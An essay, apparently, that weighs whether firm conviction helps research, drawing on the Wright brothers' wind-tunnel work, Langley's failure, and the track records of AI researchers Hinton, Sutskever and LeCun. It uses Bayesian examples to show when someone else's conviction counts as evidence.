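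The last part is right and important. Existing data doesn't tell anyone which new data to collect. Le Conte looked at how much birds weigh, whereas the Wrights watched how birds position their wings in a turn. But a person needs only a hypothesis to decide what data to collect, not a firm belief.

The claim about evidence is much weaker. The Library of Congress exhibition *The Wrights* credits Lilienthal as the first to demonstrate that air could support a man in flight. His death was evidence that gliders were hard to control, not that they couldn't stay up, and the Wrights read it that way. A Bayesian who asks what a failure makes less probable would do the same. Felin and Holweg also include in the scientific consensus the sentence about flying machines that Kelvin probably never wrote.

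Wilbur Wright also gave reasons for his belief. In May 1899 he wrote to the Smithsonian Institution, in a letter printed in *In Their Own Words*, that his observations had convinced him more firmly that human flight was "possible and practicable". A year later he told the engineer Octave Chanute that he had been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", and joked that he might lose his money or his life to this disease. Felin and Holweg quote this as a sign that he knew he seemed deluded, though they misdate the letter and say it was addressed to Langley. In the same letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), Wilbur cited as evidence that buzzards soar without flapping, which suggested to him that skill mattered more than motors. He was also trying to free only "a few months" for experiments, so his commitment was smaller than the joke suggests.

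Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, an idea they take from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. But that willingness also depends on what the person stands to gain and lose. Someone who pays 2 for a chance at 100 has shown only that she puts the chance above 2 per cent. The Wrights took up flying as a sport, and in Fred Kelly's biography *The Wright Brothers*, Orville says that if they had wanted money they would have tried something with a better chance of success.

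### Doubt, and a wooden box with a fan

The Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, Wilbur recalled telling Orville at the time that flight was fifty years away (*Great Aviation Quotes*; *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* has a slightly different wording). He was speaking seven years later and accepting a medal, an occasion that invites modesty, so he may have exaggerated. If he remembered correctly, he thought flight was possible but distant, and he kept working on it.

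That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end, and tested up to two hundred small model wings in it. In a letter printed in Shapell and Willen's *The Wright Brothers*, Orville says that the 1901 trials had proved the existing tables of air pressure unreliable, and that their laboratory work made the powered flyer possible. One of the errors was in a standard multiplier that engineers used in every calculation of lift. The accepted value was 0.005, but the Wrights' own trials gave about 0.0033, so the old calculations had overstated lift by about half. The brothers found this error, which conviction could not have revealed, because they took a disappointing result seriously.

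Wilbur was also cautious about his own safety. In a letter home, reprinted in *Letters from Wilbur Wright*, he warned that "carelessness and overconfidence" are usually more dangerous than risks people accept deliberately. He was building his machine to hold about five times his weight and testing every piece. James had described this temperament in the most useful investigator, who is eager for one answer and equally nervous about being deceived.

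Firmness of belief doesn't distinguish the aircraft project that worked from the one that didn't. Langley was at least as convinced as the Wrights. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* quotes his statement, after his aircraft fell into the Potomac in October 1903, that the accident had "in no way affected" his team's belief that it would ultimately succeed. He had $50,000 from the War Department, while the Wrights spent about $1,000 of their own. But his pilot, Charles Manly, had never flown anything, and the Wrights had made hundreds of glides before they added an engine.

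Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a favourable example and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time. That is a serious concession, because anyone deciding what to fund has to tell the two apart. *Theory-Based Entrepreneurial Search*, from the same journal, models entrepreneurs who start with a theory and update it by Bayes's rule, and therefore doesn't need beliefs that defy evidence. It finds that going back to an earlier strategy after a poor result can be the best choice, so some persistence that looks stubborn may be well calculated.

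### Can a machine go against its data?

Felin and Holweg use their theory to argue that language models can't produce new knowledge. They suggest that a model trained on everything written by 1633 would have called Galileo deluded, because most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They leave open what future systems might do.

In his early reply, *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024), Hunter asked Claude whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it said no. When he told it to act as a creative scientist who justifies unexpected phenomena, it argued that a table might be. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) similarly suggests that AI can offer contrary opinions more freely than people, who have to worry about their colleagues. But producing an odd opinion on request is easy and doesn't amount to a discovery.

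The conjectures about matrix multiplication and 3SUM are much better evidence, because AI systems disproved them even though the existing literature tended to support them. People chose the problems, but the results didn't depend on anyone being convinced of the answer in advance.

### Conviction among AI researchers

Geoffrey Hinton is the usual example of conviction in AI. He began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, when most researchers had given up on neural networks. He has often recalled that his supervisor kept telling him to give them up too, and that he would ask for another six months. His reason was a version of the argument from the brain, which learns without anyone programming it and seems to do so by changing the strength of its connections. That was good evidence that some network could learn, but not that he would find out how, or that computers would be fast enough in his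 lifetime. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that recognised the photographs in ImageNet far better than its rivals.

Hinton has been equally firm when he was wrong. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists were still in short supply in 2025, when he told the *New York Times* he had spoken too broadly. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

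Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2020 that deep learning had needed large amounts of data and computing power, and also the conviction that existing methods would work if someone combined them. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that believing something like this *has* to work keeps a researcher looking for bugs when an experiment fails. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the program has a bug, so a researcher who always trusts the data will drop good ideas.

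His argument is sound up to a point. Suppose a good idea fails 60 per cent of the time because of bugs, and a bad one fails 95 per cent of the time. One failure should lower a researcher's credence from 50 to about 39 per cent, so she should usually try again. After five independent failures, it should be about 9 per cent. She may still have reason to continue if success would be valuable enough, but if her credence is still 50 per cent, she is ignoring the evidence.

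Sutskever has changed his mind about scale. In the same interview he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and doubted that making systems another hundred times larger would transform everything. He expected progress to depend on new research again.

Yann LeCun is as firm in his doubts about language models as Hinton once was in his faith in neural networks. Like Hinton, he kept working on neural networks when they were unpopular, and the two shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for that work. LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI, because a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves, and text doesn't contain enough information about that. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds the kind of system he favours.

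Some of LeCun's supporting claims have failed. In January 2022 he told Fridman that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering questions like this correctly. In talks in 2023 he argued that if each word has a chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1 per cent and n at 1,000, that is about 1 in 23,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system can't recover from them. Models now write long, correct proofs, partly because they check and revise their work. His main claim could still be true, since a system can be excellent at mathematics but bad at physical tasks such as working in a kitchen.

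Hinton and LeCun were both right about neural networks when most of their colleagues were wrong, but they disagree about language models. That shared record is therefore no reason to trust one's conviction over the other's.

### The winners and the money

The public mostly hears from convinced people who succeeded. Suppose 1,000 researchers have unpopular ideas, each with a 5 per cent chance of working if someone pursues it for twenty years. Half of them are convinced and persist, and the rest give up. About 25 will succeed, and all of them will truthfully say that conviction kept them going. Interviewers are much less likely to talk to the other 475. Douglas Lenat became well known even though his project fell short of his goal. In 1984 he began Cyc, which was meant to give a computer common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules by hand. He worked on it until he died in 2023,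 and it never became the general intelligence he had hoped for.

Conviction also changes the outcome people are forecasting. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named the "self-fulfilling prophecy", using the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Suppose an invention needs 100 units of work and funders are paying for 5 a year, so it is twenty years away. A famous researcher announces that it will take ten, the funders believe her and double their spending, and the invention arrives in ten years. Her forecast would have been wrong if the funders had not believed it.

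Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government's research council, which then cut its support. Slow progress in Britain afterwards was therefore poor evidence that he had been right about the science.

Conviction can attract investment, and money can speed up laborious work, but it can't guarantee insight or make an impossible machine possible. Someone who counts both a researcher's conviction and the investment it attracted as evidence may be counting the same opinion twice.

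### When to be moved by someone else's conviction

A person's conviction should raise a listener's credence in a claim only if the person would have been less convinced had the claim been false. Suppose two researchers each have an idea that outsiders give a 5 per cent chance of working. The first is always convinced of her ideas, so her conviction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the listener should stay at 5 per cent. The second drops most of her ideas when early results are poor. If she stays convinced of 60 per cent of the ideas that work and 10 per cent of those that don't, her conviction has a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds go from 1:19 to 6:19, so the listener's credence should rise to 24 per cent.

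The same test applies to leaders of AI companies, who have private evidence and an interest in sounding optimistic. A listener should ask to see the evidence when the leaders can share it. Sacrifice is a weaker sign of confidence than it looks, because a person who gives up a good job for a project may think success is unlikely but care a great deal about achieving it.

A change of mind is often more informative than a lifelong conviction, because something must have caused it. In May 2023 Hinton said that he had expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 30 to 50 years and now thought it would take 5 to 20, though without much confidence. He had just left Google, partly to speak freely about the dangers, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. Sutskever's doubts about scale went against the view that had made him well known, although they also suited his new company, which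 was relying on research. Agreement between Sutskever and Hinton is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers, because Sutskever was Hinton's student.
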